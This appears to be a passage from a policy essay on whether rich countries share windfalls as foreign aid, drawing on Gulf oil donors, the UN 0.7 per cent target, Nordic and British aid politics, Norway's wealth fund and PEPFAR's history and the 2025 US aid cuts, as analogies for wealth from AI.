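The UAE became very generous again when its rulers saw a threat. In 2013, Egypt's army overthrew a president from the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE opposed. The UAE's aid reached about 1.3 per cent of its national income that year, and most of it went to Egypt. By the end of the decade, aid had fallen to roughly half a per cent of national income.

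Gulf donors have also become more demanding. Dunne (2020) reported in *As Gulf Donors Shift Priorities, Arab States Search for Aid* that many Arab states had lost the "cushion" of Gulf support and were looking for money elsewhere. Alhurra's *The GCC's Money Game* describes a shift from large, unconditional payments to aid that depends on political and economic conditions.

In 2025, while the rich democracies made their record cut, the UAE raised its aid by 55.5 per cent in real terms, according to the OECD, largely through humanitarian aid to Gaza and the West Bank. Qatar's aid rose by 23.4 per cent, while Kuwait's fell by 20.3 per cent, mainly because Kuwait lent less. Saudi Arabia, historically the largest Gulf donor, is missing from the OECD's list, so there is no comparable total for the region. Asharq Al-Awsat's *GCC Countries Provided $6.1 Billion in Aid in 2025* (2026) reports that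 the Gulf's statistical centre counted $6.1 billion in relief aid from six countries, or 21.7 per cent of the world total.

Budget pressure may explain some of the differences between donors. According to Arab Center Washington DC's *US Policy and Gulf Arab Interests*, Kuwait needed an oil price of $81 a barrel to balance its 2025 budget, while the UAE needed $50 and Qatar $45. The UAE and Qatar, which had room in their budgets, gave more, while Kuwait, which did not, gave less, but three donors in a single year are weak evidence.

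Qatar's increase did not last. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 (Benaim and Ewers 2026, *America and the Gulf Still Need Each Other*). Iranian strikes and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz then forced Qatar to stop producing liquefied natural gas, its main export. By August it had cut foreign aid by about 85 per cent and the budgets of some state bodies by up to 30 per cent, according to a Financial Times report (summarised in Lion 2026, *Qatar Implements Sweeping Spending Cuts Amid Regional Conflict*). The government ran a second-quarter deficit of $5.8 billion (Sergie 2026, *Iran war blows hole in Qatar budget*).

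The International Monetary Fund expected Qatar's economy to shrink by 8.6 per cent in 2026, but the country's sovereign wealth fund holds about half a trillion dollars for a population of 3.2 million, most of them foreign workers. The quarterly deficit was about 1 per cent of the fund. Qatar gave some $480 million a year in 2006–08, and even twice that would be 0.2 per cent of the fund today. Qatar could easily have kept giving, but it cut aid by a far larger percentage than it cut spending at home. Other Gulf aid budgets are under pressure too, according to the Hoover Institution's *Why America's Gulf Allies Are Rethinking Aid*.

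### How closely oil resembles AI

The Gulf is in one respect a favourable test of the abundance assumption, because its governments already owned the oil money and could give it away by decree. AI wealth will belong mainly to companies and their shareholders, so sharing it will require governments to tax it or owners to give it voluntarily. However, rulers with the power to give by decree can also stop giving that way, and voters do not always prevent generosity. Norway, a democracy with large oil savings, gave 1.03 per cent of its national income in 2025.

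The Gulf donors also gave to protect themselves, a motive the United States largely lacks. They were small and hard to defend, and their poorer neighbours had larger populations and shared their language and religion. Their giving rose sharply when war or revolution threatened them. A United States made rich by AI might worry about migration or instability abroad, but no poor country could overrun it as Iraq overran Kuwait.

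Other differences make the comparison too pessimistic. Oil prices fall, but income from AI might keep growing, so there need not be a collapse like that of the 1980s. The downward trend Neumayer found would still be a concern, because he had allowed for changes in oil income. Poor countries also paid for part of the oil windfall, while AI could make some of the things they buy cheaper. And the economy could grow far more than the Gulf's did. If the world's rich countries became ten times richer and gave the 0.46 per cent that Arab donors gave in 2011, they would provide about $3 trillion a year.

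## The countries that reached the 0.7 per cent target, and Britain's retreat from it

A few rich democracies have for decades given at least 0.7 per cent of their income as aid, though donors as a group have never given much more than half that share since the United Nations set the target. In 2025 Norway gave 1.03 per cent, Luxembourg 0.99, Sweden 0.85 and Denmark 0.72, according to the OECD. Together these four supplied less than a tenth of all aid, but their governments, unlike the Gulf's rulers, answer to voters who could replace them for giving too much.

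Britain first met the 0.7 per cent target in 2013 and wrote it into law in 2015. In 2025 its government decided to cut aid to 0.3 per cent of gross national income by 2027.

### Where the number came from

The idea of a target began in 1958, when the World Council of Churches asked rich countries to give at least 1 per cent of their national income in grants and cheap loans. Clemens and Moss (2005), in *Ghost of 0.7%*, found no calculation behind the figure and suspect that the Council picked a round number about twice what was then flowing to poor countries. The UN General Assembly adopted 1 per cent as a "hope" in 1960, but its version included private investment. Governments cannot control private investment, as the OECD points out in its short history of the target, so officials began to look for a figure for aid alone.

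In 1969 the Pearson Commission, a panel led by the former Canadian prime minister Lester Pearson, set a target of 0.7 per cent for donors to reach by 1975, or by 1980 at the latest. Sartaj Aziz, who worked for the commission, told Clemens and Moss that the staff had debated 0.70 and 0.75 and chosen the lower figure as "simple, attainable and adequate". They thought 0.6 was too modest, because donors had already given 0.54 per cent in 1961 and France had reached 0.72 by 1968.

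Economists had meanwhile produced estimates that seemed to support the original 1 per cent. They assumed that growth depends on investment and that foreigners must supply whatever investment poor countries cannot pay for from their own savings:

money needed from abroad = poor countries' GDP × (capital per dollar of output × growth target − savings rate)

Clemens and Moss reconstructed the calculation for the poorest countries, which in 1963 had a combined GDP of $98.5 billion and saved 13.1 per cent of it. If each dollar of yearly output requires $3.50 of capital, growing by 6 per cent a year requires investment of 21 per cent of GDP. The gap between savings and required investment was therefore 7.9 per cent of GDP, or $7.8 billion, which was 0.64 per cent of rich countries' income. Including middle-income countries raises the figure to about 1 per cent of rich countries' income.

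By 2003 the poorest countries were saving 20.3 per cent of a much larger GDP, and the same calculation gives a gap of about $7.7 billion. Rich countries' income had grown 23-fold in current dollars, so the gap was only 0.03 per cent of it. Clemens and Moss wanted to show that the method was unsound, not to recommend giving so little. Economists no longer believe that growth follows from investment as mechanically as the method assumes.

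The 0.7 per cent target is a nearly arbitrary measure of what poor countries need, but it can still serve as a rule for sharing growth. If every donor had met the target in 2025, aid would have been about $470 billion instead of $174 billion.

Governments were careful to commit only to trying to reach the 0.7 per cent target. Under the UN General Assembly's *International Development Strategy for the Second United Nations Development Decade* (1970), each rich country "will exert its best efforts" to reach it by the middle of the decade. The official notes to Britain's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* state that this resolution "committed" rich countries to the target, a common misreading. Clemens and Moss found that no government had promised at the UN to reach it.

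The United States would not go even that far. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of "our aversion to targetry", and a colleague thought that asking Congress for 0.7 per cent would do more harm than good. Switzerland, which was not yet a UN member, did not adopt the target either.

### Who met it

| Country | First met the target | Aid effort, 2025 | Change in aid in 2025, real terms |
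|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1974 | 0.85% | +9.6% |
| Netherlands | 1975 | about 0.6% | −4.9% |
| Norway | 1976 | 1.03% | +1.7% |
| Denmark | 1978 | 0.72% | +3.0% |
| Finland | 1991, for one year | about 0.4% | −5.4% |
| Luxembourg | 2000 | 0.99% | +8.9% |
| Britain | 2013 | about 0.43% | −10.8% |
| Germany | 2016 | about 0.56% | −17.4% |
| Switzerland | never | about 0.5% | −7.1% |
| Japan | never | about 0.35% | −5.6% |
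| United States | never | about 0.1% | −56.9% |

The development news site Devex gives the starting years for Sweden, the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Luxembourg, and the aid analysts Randel and German give Finland's. The shares marked "about" are estimates.

Income explains little about which countries reached the target. Switzerland is about as rich per person as Norway but gives half as large a share of its income. Americans have higher average incomes than Swedes, but their government gave less than an eighth of Sweden's share in 2025. In the mid-1990s Japan's income per head, at market exchange rates, was well above Denmark's, but Japan gave a little under 0.3 per cent of its income and Denmark nearly 1 per cent. Aid from Canada, Pearson's own country, peaked at 0.54 per cent in 1975, according to the House of Commons of Canada.

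Germany is on the list because donors can count spending on refugees at home as aid. In 2016 it had just taken in hundreds of thousands of asylum seekers, and about a quarter of its reported aid was spent on refugees inside Germany. Without that spending it would have given a little over 0.5 per cent.

All four countries above the target were among the few donors that raised their aid in 2025. This may be partly luck, because one year's total depends on when large payments to international bodies are due. Sweden's increase came from such payments, while Luxembourg's came mainly from aid to Ukraine and emergency relief. Still, the four countries had a longer record of giving than most of the donors that cut, and they could have cut their aid without falling to the average.

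### Why the Nordic countries gave more

In 1960 Sweden gave about 0.05 per cent of its income in aid and Norway about 0.1 per cent, far below the donor average, although both were already prosperous. Over the next fifteen years Sweden's share rose to about 0.8 per cent, while its income per head grew by only a little over half.

Organisations with large memberships had already built support for aid. Norwegian and Swedish missionary societies had worked in Africa and Asia since the nineteenth century, and supporters at home read the missionaries' letters and paid for their schools and clinics. In 1952 dozens of Swedish organisations, including trade unions, cooperatives and churches, formed a joint committee to promote technical assistance. Norway began a fisheries project in southern India the same year. Leaders of its governing Labour Party hoped, among other things, to offer a peaceful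 cause to members who disliked the country's recent entry into NATO.

Social democratic governments then built up the aid budgets, and Sweden's Liberals and Norway's Christian Democrats often pressed for more. In 1962 the Swedish government presented a bill that described aid as an extension of solidarity at home and endorsed a goal of 1 per cent. Parliament later set a timetable for reaching it. The centre-right coalition that governed Sweden from 2006 to 2014 kept aid at around 1 per cent. A party that wanted to cut aid would therefore have had to break an agreement with its likely coalition partners for a fairly small saving.

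Denmark shows how much that agreement mattered. Its parliament voted in the 1980s to raise aid to 1 per cent. Denmark reached that level in 1992 and held it for about a decade. In 2001 a centre-right government took office with the support of the Danish People's Party, which opposed immigration and wanted less aid. Aid soon fell to about 0.8 per cent. Another centre-right government reduced it to roughly 0.7 after 2015. The cuts stopped there because going below the UN target would have taken Denmark out of the small group of countries that met it.

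Nordic governments also pay charities, churches and unions to carry out part of their aid, which gives these groups a reason to defend it. A Norwegian church with staff in Mozambique, for example, can lobby Norwegian politicians for aid to people who cannot vote in Norway. Such lobbying partly replaces the domestic pressure that made pensions grow. The arrangement also gives critics an argument, because an organisation that depends on aid money is not a neutral judge of how much the country should give.

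Sweden and Norway have aid agencies outside their foreign ministries, an arrangement linked to higher giving in the regressions described earlier. But it cannot be essential to reaching the target, because Denmark and the Netherlands, which also reached it, run their aid from their foreign ministries.

Having a small population and few or no former colonies may also have helped countries reach the target. Most studies reviewed by Fuchs and colleagues find that countries with smaller populations give a larger share of their income, perhaps because small societies are more cohesive or because they must give a larger share to make an aid programme big enough to be worth running. Fuchs and colleagues' own estimates also suggest that donors give less when more people live in their former colonies, possibly because countries without an empire use aid to build relationships that former colonial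 powers already have. That could help explain why the Nordic countries give so much, but Switzerland had no empire either and has not reached the target.

### The welfare-state explanation

Two influential works argue that generous welfare states lead countries to give more aid. In *Moral Vision in International Politics* (1993), the political scientist David Lumsdaine traced aid to the same concern about poverty that had produced social programmes at home. He found that countries gave more aid when they had higher social spending, stronger social democratic parties, more public support for aid and more private giving to poor countries.

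Noël and Thérien (1995), in *From domestic to international justice*, argued that the design of a welfare state matters more than its cost. In a universal system, nearly everyone qualifies for similar benefits as a citizen. They argued that people who grow up with such a system come to see equality as a principle and find it natural to apply it abroad. A system that ties benefits to occupation or past earnings may cost just as much without having this effect.

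They tested this with an index devised by the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen, which scores countries on how many adults their benefits cover and how equal those benefits are. The index alone accounted for 61 per cent of the differences in donors' average aid effort between 1971 and 1989. Spending on social transfers accounted for 31 per cent, and the two together for 76 per cent. Leaving out any one of the 16 countries did not change the result. Austria fits the theory well. Its Socialist Party governed alone from 1970 to 1983, but its welfare state scored low on the index and it gave little aid.

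These correlations are strong, but they come from very few countries, and the Nordic countries top both lists. Anything else the Nordic countries have in common, such as Lutheran churches, small populations or high trust in government, would produce much the same pattern.

Zimmerman's *The determinants of foreign aid* tested each step of the argument on data up to 2005. Esping-Andersen's original scores predicted aid around 1980. But two other researchers had since rebuilt the index from public data, and with their scores the estimated effect for 1980 was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. Their scores for 2002 predicted aid, which makes the 1980 result harder to interpret. A separate measure of benefit generosity predicted aid in both periods.

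The relationship weakened when Zimmerman followed 18 countries over time instead of comparing them in a single year. When the analysis accounted for each country's previous aid and for events affecting all donors, the effect of benefit levels was almost exactly zero. The effect was positive in some other versions, but those left out one of these controls or captured only short-run changes.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that welfare states increase aid through public opinion. Noël and Thérien expected people in universal welfare states to be keener on helping poor countries. In surveys from 12 European countries, Zimmerman found that support was lower where benefits were more generous, after accounting for income and other factors. There were only 70 survey results, and the question was whether helping poor countries is important, not whether governments should pay for it. This evidence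 is too limited to show that welfare states make people selfish, but it doesn't support the idea that they make people generous to foreigners.

Zimmerman also found that public support for helping poor countries was higher where incomes were higher. In the original survey data, however, higher support did not lead to more aid.

The timing is also a problem for the theory. In 1960 Sweden already spent about a tenth of its income on social programmes but gave almost nothing abroad. A welfare state may make aid easier to defend once a country has decided to give it. Swedish politicians argued for aid in the language of domestic solidarity, so the theory partly explains how they persuaded people. But someone still had to make the argument, and in most countries with large welfare states nobody made it successfully.

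### Norway's oil money

Norway is the best available example of a democracy that received a windfall. Companies found a large oil field in the Norwegian North Sea in 1969, and production began in 1971. The country became a net exporter of oil in the mid-1970s.

| Year | Norway's aid effort, approximate | Stage of the oil economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.32% | Before production |
| 1975 | 0.65% | Exports just beginning |
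| 1990 | 1.17% | Parliament creates the wealth fund |
| 2000 | 0.76% | Fund worth 386 billion kroner |
| 2013 | 1.07% | Fund worth 5 trillion kroner |
| 2022 | 0.86% | Record income from gas |
| 2025 | 1.03% | Fund worth about 21 trillion kroner |

Norway doubled the share of national income it gave as aid between 1970 and 1975, before oil had made the state rich, and parliament was already aiming for 1 per cent by the end of the decade. Sweden raised its share just as fast without any oil. Oil revenue therefore did not create Norway's generosity, though it probably helped to preserve it. Sweden and Finland both cut aid during the banking crises of the early 1990s, Finland by more than half, whereas Norway had enough revenue to avoid a cut on that scale.

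Norway's aid has stayed above 0.7 per cent of national income for almost fifty years, while its income per head has more than doubled. This is the clearest example of the constant-share version of the abundance assumption. Norway never gave close to the 6 or 8 per cent that Gulf donors gave in the 1970s, but its share did not later collapse as theirs did.

Norway looks less generous when its aid is compared with its savings. The state puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and by the end of 2025 this was worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Aid that year was about $5.6 billion, or less than 0.3 per cent of the fund, down from nearly 3 per cent in 2000, even though aid had risen as a share of income.

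Both measures are correct. National income includes the interest and dividends the fund receives, but not the rise in the price of its shares, which accounts for much of its growth. Governments set aid targets as a percentage of national income, so the targets leave these gains out. If most of the new wealth from AI also takes the form of rising share prices, a country could give 0.7 per cent of its national income every year while sharing a shrinking fraction of what its people own.

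Norwegian governments have good reasons to limit spending from the fund. Oil and gas will run out, and large withdrawals would push up prices at home. Under a rule adopted in 2001 and tightened in 2017, they should spend only the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3 per cent a year. But 3 per cent of the $2 trillion fund is about $60 billion, more than ten times the aid budget, and most of the money that Norway allows itself to spend goes to Norwegians.

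Gas prices soared in 2022 with the war in Ukraine, and the Norwegian state's net income from oil and gas rose to more than four times its 2021 level. Aid fell from 0.93 to 0.86 per cent of national income because income grew faster than aid. In its draft budget for 2023, the government proposed only about 0.75 per cent, arguing that national income was abnormally high. It thus treated its 1 per cent goal as a rule for ordinary years. It then created a large support programme for Ukraine, which took aid back above 1 per cent. Norway saved most of the windfall, and much of the extra aid went to Ukraine, a European country at war with Norway's neighbour Russia.

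### How Sweden and the Netherlands loosened the link

Sweden's new centre-right coalition abandoned the 1 per cent goal in 2022. It relied on the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party that had long wanted to cut aid. The government replaced the percentage with a fixed budget of 56 billion kronor a year for 2023 to 2025 and 53 billion a year for 2026 to 2028.

The change means that growth reduces aid's share of national income, without any minister announcing a cut, unless politicians act to raise the sum. Under a fixed percentage, aid rises automatically with national income, and politicians have to act to stop it. If national income grows by 4 per cent a year in cash terms, a fixed sum's share of it falls by about a third in ten years. If AI raised growth to 15 per cent, the share would fall by three-quarters over the same period.

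Sweden has also changed who receives the money. In December 2025 the government announced that it would phase out development aid to Bolivia, Liberia, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, and give more to Ukraine. It had already ended long-standing agreements with Swedish charities that ran aid projects, which weakened some of the groups best able to defend the budget. Sweden is still above the UN target, and a later government could restore the earlier percentage.

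The Netherlands fell below the target in 2013, after meeting it for 38 years. A coalition of the centre-right Liberals and the Labour Party had agreed to cut about €1 billion a year from aid while it reduced the budget deficit. The Dutch share recovered to 0.75 per cent in 2015, but only because the country was spending far more on asylum seekers. A right-wing coalition formed in 2024 planned to cut €2.4 billion a year from 2027, which would have brought aid to about 0.44 per cent by the end of the decade.

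The Dutch had met the target for four decades, through recessions, the end of the Cold War and governments of left and right, but voters had not come to see aid as an entitlement. In both countries, aid lost its protection when established parties needed savings or the support of a party hostile to aid.

### How Britain reached the target

Britain's rise was unusually fast. In 1999 it gave 0.24 per cent of its income, about the donor average. Tony Blair's Labour government, elected in 1997, had created a separate Department for International Development with its own cabinet minister, and in 2004 it promised to reach 0.7 per cent by 2013.

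The 2005 campaign made it politically risky to oppose that promise. Several hundred charities, churches and unions joined under the name Make Poverty History, and millions of people wore its white wristband. In July about 200,000 people marched through Edinburgh, days before Blair hosted the G8 leaders at Gleneagles. Pop stars held concerts around the world to put pressure on those leaders.

Clemens and Moss list six European countries that pledged in 2005 to reach 0.7 per cent by 2015: Belgium, Britain, Finland, France, Ireland and Spain. Only Britain met the target. That success rate might inform how we judge promises of future generosity from governments or companies.

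David Cameron became Conservative leader at the end of 2005 and wanted voters to see his party as more compassionate. He adopted Labour's target and kept it when he became prime minister in 2010, in coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who also supported it. His government cut most departments' budgets heavily but protected health and aid. In 2013 aid rose by more than a quarter in real terms and reached 0.7 per cent.

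British aid rose from about 0.36 per cent of national income in 2007 to almost double that share six years later. Income per head fell slightly over the same period, after the financial crisis, so rising wealth cannot explain the increase. All three main parties had promised to reach 0.7 per cent, so each could keep the promise without giving its rivals an advantage, and voters who disliked it had no major party to turn to.

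Opposition grew once Britain was spending the money. Some newspapers campaigned against the target with stories of waste, and the UK Independence Party promised to cut aid. There were also reasonable objections. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found in 2015 that having to hit a precise figure each calendar year made it harder to get good value, because officials had to find enough projects to spend the money on before the end of December.

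### Why the Act did not bind

The 2015 Act began as a bill from a backbench Liberal Democrat, Michael Moore, and passed with support from all the main parties. It required the minister responsible for aid to ensure that Britain met the 0.7 per cent target every year.

If Britain missed the target, the minister had to explain why to Parliament in writing, and could cite the state of the economy, the public finances or events abroad. The minister also had to describe what the government would do to meet the target the following year. The Act ruled out any other remedy, and missing the target did not make any government decision unlawful, so a charity could not ask a court to order the spending.

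Stronger wording in the Act might not have lasted much longer. Parliament can repeal any earlier Act by a simple majority, and it votes each year on how much departments may spend. Only members of Parliament could enforce the duty, and they might want to escape it. The Act gave no person or country abroad a right to any money, whereas East Germans had legal rights to their pensions after reunification.

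### From 0.7 to 0.3 per cent

The pandemic gave the government a reason to miss the target. In June 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced that he would merge the aid department into the Foreign Office. In November his chancellor, Rishi Sunak, said that aid would fall to 0.5 per cent in 2021, although the Conservatives had promised in the 2019 election to keep it at 0.7. A YouGov poll found about two-thirds of the public in favour of the cut, whereas other surveys have found majorities in favour of more aid. The difference suggests that much depends on whether people are thinking about their own country's finances.

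Britain's economy had shrunk by about a tenth in 2020, so aid would have fallen even if the country had kept to 0.7 per cent. Lowering the percentage cut aid by roughly another £4 billion a year. Britain cut its funding for the campaign to eradicate polio by 95 per cent and roughly halved its pledge to Yemen, which was in a civil war.

Sunak described the reduction as temporary. In July 2021 the House of Commons voted by 333 to 298 to restore 0.7 per cent only when official forecasts showed that the government was no longer borrowing for day-to-day spending and that its debt was falling. No recent government had met these conditions for long. Former prime minister Theresa May was among the Conservatives who voted against.

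The government then treated 0.5 per cent as a ceiling. In 2022 it spent £3.7 billion of its aid, or 29 per cent, on refugees and asylum seekers in Britain, much of it on hotel rooms. The Treasury provided some extra money, but most of the cost came out of programmes abroad. People in poor countries therefore lost much more aid than they would have from the move from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent alone.

Labour returned to power in 2024 promising to restore 0.7 per cent when the public finances allowed. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, instead announced that aid would fall to 0.3 per cent by 2027, the lowest share since 1999, to help raise defence spending to 2.5 per cent of GDP. His development minister, Anneliese Dodds, resigned. The cut saves about £6 billion a year, which is small compared with Britain's longer-term defence plans.

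Starmer could cut aid without repealing the Act, and he faced little pressure from the Conservatives to keep it up. They had been in government when the Act passed, but in October 2025 they proposed cutting aid to 0.1 per cent. The agreement between the parties had once made it risky to oppose the target, but by then politicians were taking a risk if they defended it. British aid fell by 10.8 per cent in real terms in 2025, before most of the planned reduction had taken effect.

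## The American AIDS programme and the end of USAID

In January 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS abroad. The resulting programme, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), is the largest commitment any country has made against a single disease. Congress has since given it over $130 billion, according to *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026), a fact sheet from the American health research organisation KFF. In 2024 the programme supported drug treatment for 20.6 million people, and by its own estimate it has saved 26 million lives.

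On those figures, each life saved cost about $5,000. PEPFAR's 2026 budget of $6 billion is about 0.02 per cent of American national income. The programme is therefore the best evidence so far for the cheap-goods version of the abundance assumption, in which a tiny share of a rich country's income can do a great deal for the poor.

### From $10,000 a year to under $50

Antiretroviral drugs suppress HIV but do not cure it, so patients take them for life. In 2000 a year's supply of the usual three-drug combination cost $10,000 to $15,000. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered it to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350. At the time, Indian law allowed patents on the process for making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so several firms could copy the drugs and undercut each other. Large orders and simpler pills later brought the price below $45.

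The price of AIDS drugs had fallen by more than 95 per cent before PEPFAR existed, yet few Africans had benefited. Bush told Congress in 2003 that only about 50,000 people in Africa were getting the drugs, while more than 4 million needed them immediately. Governments in the least developed countries were spending roughly $7 per person a year on all health care, so they could not afford the drugs even at $300 per patient a year.

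Treatment also requires tests, clinics, trained staff and reliable deliveries. PEPFAR's direct budget, which excludes American contributions to international funds, is now $4.7 billion, or about $230 for each person on treatment. A year's drugs for one person cost about a fifth of that.

Cheap drugs allowed PEPFAR to support treatment for many more people per dollar. Its direct budget peaked at $5.0 billion in 2010, when it supported treatment for about 3.2 million people. By 2024 it was supporting more than six times as many with slightly less money.

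Some economists had opposed paying for treatment. Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes a 2005 column in which Emily Oster wrote that "treating HIV doesn't pay", because the same money would save more lives if spent on prevention. Her argument was reasonable at the prices of the time, but prices kept falling. Researchers also found that patients whose treatment fully suppresses the virus do not pass it to sexual partners, so treatment also prevents infections. And Oster's comparison assumed that the same budget would be available for prevention, when Congress might never have voted as much money for condoms.

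### Estimating the lives saved

The simplest way to estimate PEPFAR's effect is to compare the countries it focused on with similar countries it didn't focus on. In 2012, Eran Bendavid of Stanford University and his colleagues made this comparison for African countries. A later replication, *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality*, gives their figures for deaths per 1,000 adults.

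| | 2003 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEPFAR's focus countries | 8.3 | 4.1 | −4.2 |
| Other African countries | 8.5 | 6.9 | −1.6 |

Death rates fell in both groups, so the method, called difference-in-differences, credits PEPFAR only with the extra fall:

effect = −4.2 − (−1.6) = −2.6 deaths per 1,000 adults

The replication found almost the same effect, −2.5. Bendavid's team calculated that PEPFAR saved more than 740,000 lives between 2004 and 2008, as Straube (2012) reported in *PEPFAR Works*. The calculation assumes that without PEPFAR, death rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel. They had done so before 2003, but nobody can check whether they would have continued to.

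*Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief* (Gaumer, Luan and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to 90 recipient countries and 67 others, and estimated that PEPFAR had cut deaths from all causes by 10 to 21 per cent by 2018. The lower estimate comes from a model that also adjusts for yearly health spending by other donors and by the countries themselves.

In November 2026, Crown, Stenoien and colleagues published a much larger estimate of the deaths averted between 2004 and 2022, 84.6 million, in *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries*. For each year, they multiplied the estimated fall in the death rate by the combined population of 30 countries. In 2007, for example, 1.69 fewer deaths per 1,000 people in a population of 1.07 billion gives about 1.8 million deaths averted.

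This estimate is hard to believe as a measure of PEPFAR alone. It includes 672,000 deaths averted in 2004, when the programme had barely begun, though the figure for that year is not statistically significant. It also includes 7.3 million for 2022, several times the number of people AIDS killed worldwide in its worst year. PEPFAR probably did save people from other diseases by improving clinics and laboratories. But the comparison countries were healthier to begin with and had very little HIV, so the estimate may also include reductions in malaria and child deaths that PEPFAR didn't cause. The figure of 26 million is safer because it counts only deaths from HIV.

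### An unlikely coalition

PEPFAR passed because people who agreed on little else wanted it. American wealth does not explain why it began when it did, since the country had recently been through a recession, the budget was in deficit and the Iraq war was weeks away.

AIDS activists had made the lack of treatment embarrassing. In 1999 members of the protest group ACT UP disrupted Vice President Al Gore's campaign events because the US government was pressing South Africa over a law that would allow cheaper medicines. Doctors such as Paul Farmer, who treated patients in rural Haiti, showed that poor people could keep to the treatment, which some officials had doubted.

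In Congress, much of the early pressure came from the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members, nearly all Democrats. Ron Dellums, a former member, campaigned for an "AIDS Marshall Plan" for Africa. Barbara Lee of California worked with Jim Leach, a Republican, to turn part of the idea into law in 2000. Leach later said that PEPFAR would be "the most justified financial expense" Congress had undertaken, according to Co-Equal's *PEPFAR*.

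Evangelical Christians persuaded conservative Republicans to support spending on AIDS abroad. Many churches supported mission hospitals in Africa, where staff were watching patients die. In February 2002 the preacher Franklin Graham held a conference on AIDS in Washington, where Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina said he was ashamed of having done so little. Helms had spent decades attacking foreign aid as money thrown down rat holes, and had fought spending on AIDS at home because he blamed gay men for the disease. Within weeks he was asking for $500 million to stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. He had come to see African mothers and children as innocent victims, though his view of homosexuality had not changed. This fits Peter Lindert's finding that people give more readily to those they can identify with.

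The coalition also made a security argument. American intelligence agencies warned that AIDS could destabilise large countries, and after September 2001 more politicians worried about failing states. Senator Richard Lugar argued that PEPFAR would improve attitudes in Africa towards the United States.

Bush made the programme much bigger than most of its supporters expected. He told aides to design something large enough to change the epidemic, and a small group that included Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known AIDS scientist, worked on it in secret for months. Bush liked to say that much is required of those to whom much is given. The House approved the plan by 375 votes to 41. To hold the coalition together, Congress recommended in the law that 55 per cent of the money go to treatment and that a third of prevention money go to promoting abstinence until marriage. It made both shares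 compulsory from 2006.

### What protected it, and for how long

PEPFAR kept its funding under Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump in his first term and Joe Biden. Congress set the amount in each year's budget, separately from other aid. It also required at least half of the direct funding to go to treatment and care, and a tenth to orphans and vulnerable children. A coordinator with the rank of ambassador ran the programme, and each main recipient country had a yearly plan with expected results.

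Counting patients made cuts politically awkward. Opponents could ask how many people would lose their drugs, which is a much harder question to ask about a programme to improve local government. Trump proposed large cuts during his first term, and Congress rejected them.

With these protections, PEPFAR's direct budget fell only slightly between 2010 and 2025, but American national income roughly doubled in current dollars, so the budget's share of income halved. The coalition behind the programme was also weakening. Congress had renewed it for five years at a time in 2008, 2013 and 2018, but in 2024, after a dispute over whether some recipients promoted abortion, Congress renewed it for only one year. When that renewal expired on 25 March 2025, PEPFAR itself remained permanent law, but eight provisions with time limits lapsed, including the spending requirements for treatment and orphans.

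### The freeze

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump suspended almost all foreign aid for review. Theopista Masenge, a paediatrician, was starting children on new HIV treatments at a hospital in Mbeya, Tanzania, when a caller told her to stop work (Kent, 2026, *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission*). A waiver soon allowed "life-saving" HIV services to resume, but it excluded most prevention, and many clinics had no staff or money to restart.

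The administration then dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had carried out about 60 per cent of PEPFAR's direct work. Elon Musk, the world's richest man and the owner of an AI company, led the cost-cutting team that began the closure. On 10 March the administration announced it was cancelling 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, and on 1 July the agency stopped operating. According to a KFF count cited in DevelopmentAid's *One year on*, officials ended about 80 per cent of USAID's 770 global health awards.

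American aid fell by 56.9 per cent in 2025, the largest cut any donor has made in a single year, while the American economy grew by about 2 per cent. The cut saved roughly $38 billion, or about 0.12 per cent of national income. The United States had been the largest donor in 56 of the previous 65 years, and Germany overtook it by $135 million, according to the OECD.

Congress had not voted for most of this. It kept appropriating money for global health at a fairly even level, but the administration stopped or slowed the payments, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). When the White House asked Congress in mid-2025 to cancel foreign aid it had already approved, Republican senators insisted on removing a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, so the coalition could still win a vote. But earmarks only determine how officials divide the money they spend, and could not make the administration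 release it.

### What happened to patients

The Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* compares PEPFAR's results before and after the freeze, using data the State Department had not yet officially released.

| People supported by PEPFAR, millions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On treatment at year's end | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| Tested for HIV | 84 | 67 |
| Tested positive | 1.7 | 1.3 |
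| Recorded as having the virus suppressed | 16.0 | 14.7 |

The reported number of people on treatment fell sharply during 2025 before recovering. The combined drop across 31 countries was 3.7 million, including 2.9 million in South Africa, and most countries had returned to their earlier levels by September. amfAR's *PEPFAR Program Status* explains that clinics that lost their grants often stopped sending in reports, so some of the fall may not have been real. Some of these patients may still have missed their drugs, and the true number on treatment can't be determined from the totals.

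Jeremy Lewin, who runs foreign assistance at the State Department, called the treatment figures "very, very good" (Miolene, *Real PEPFAR figures show decline*, 2026). His praise has some basis, because many experts had expected far worse, but the official total includes 3 million people whose own governments provided their care (Reuters, *US HIV aid provided to 20.6 million as of September*, 2026).

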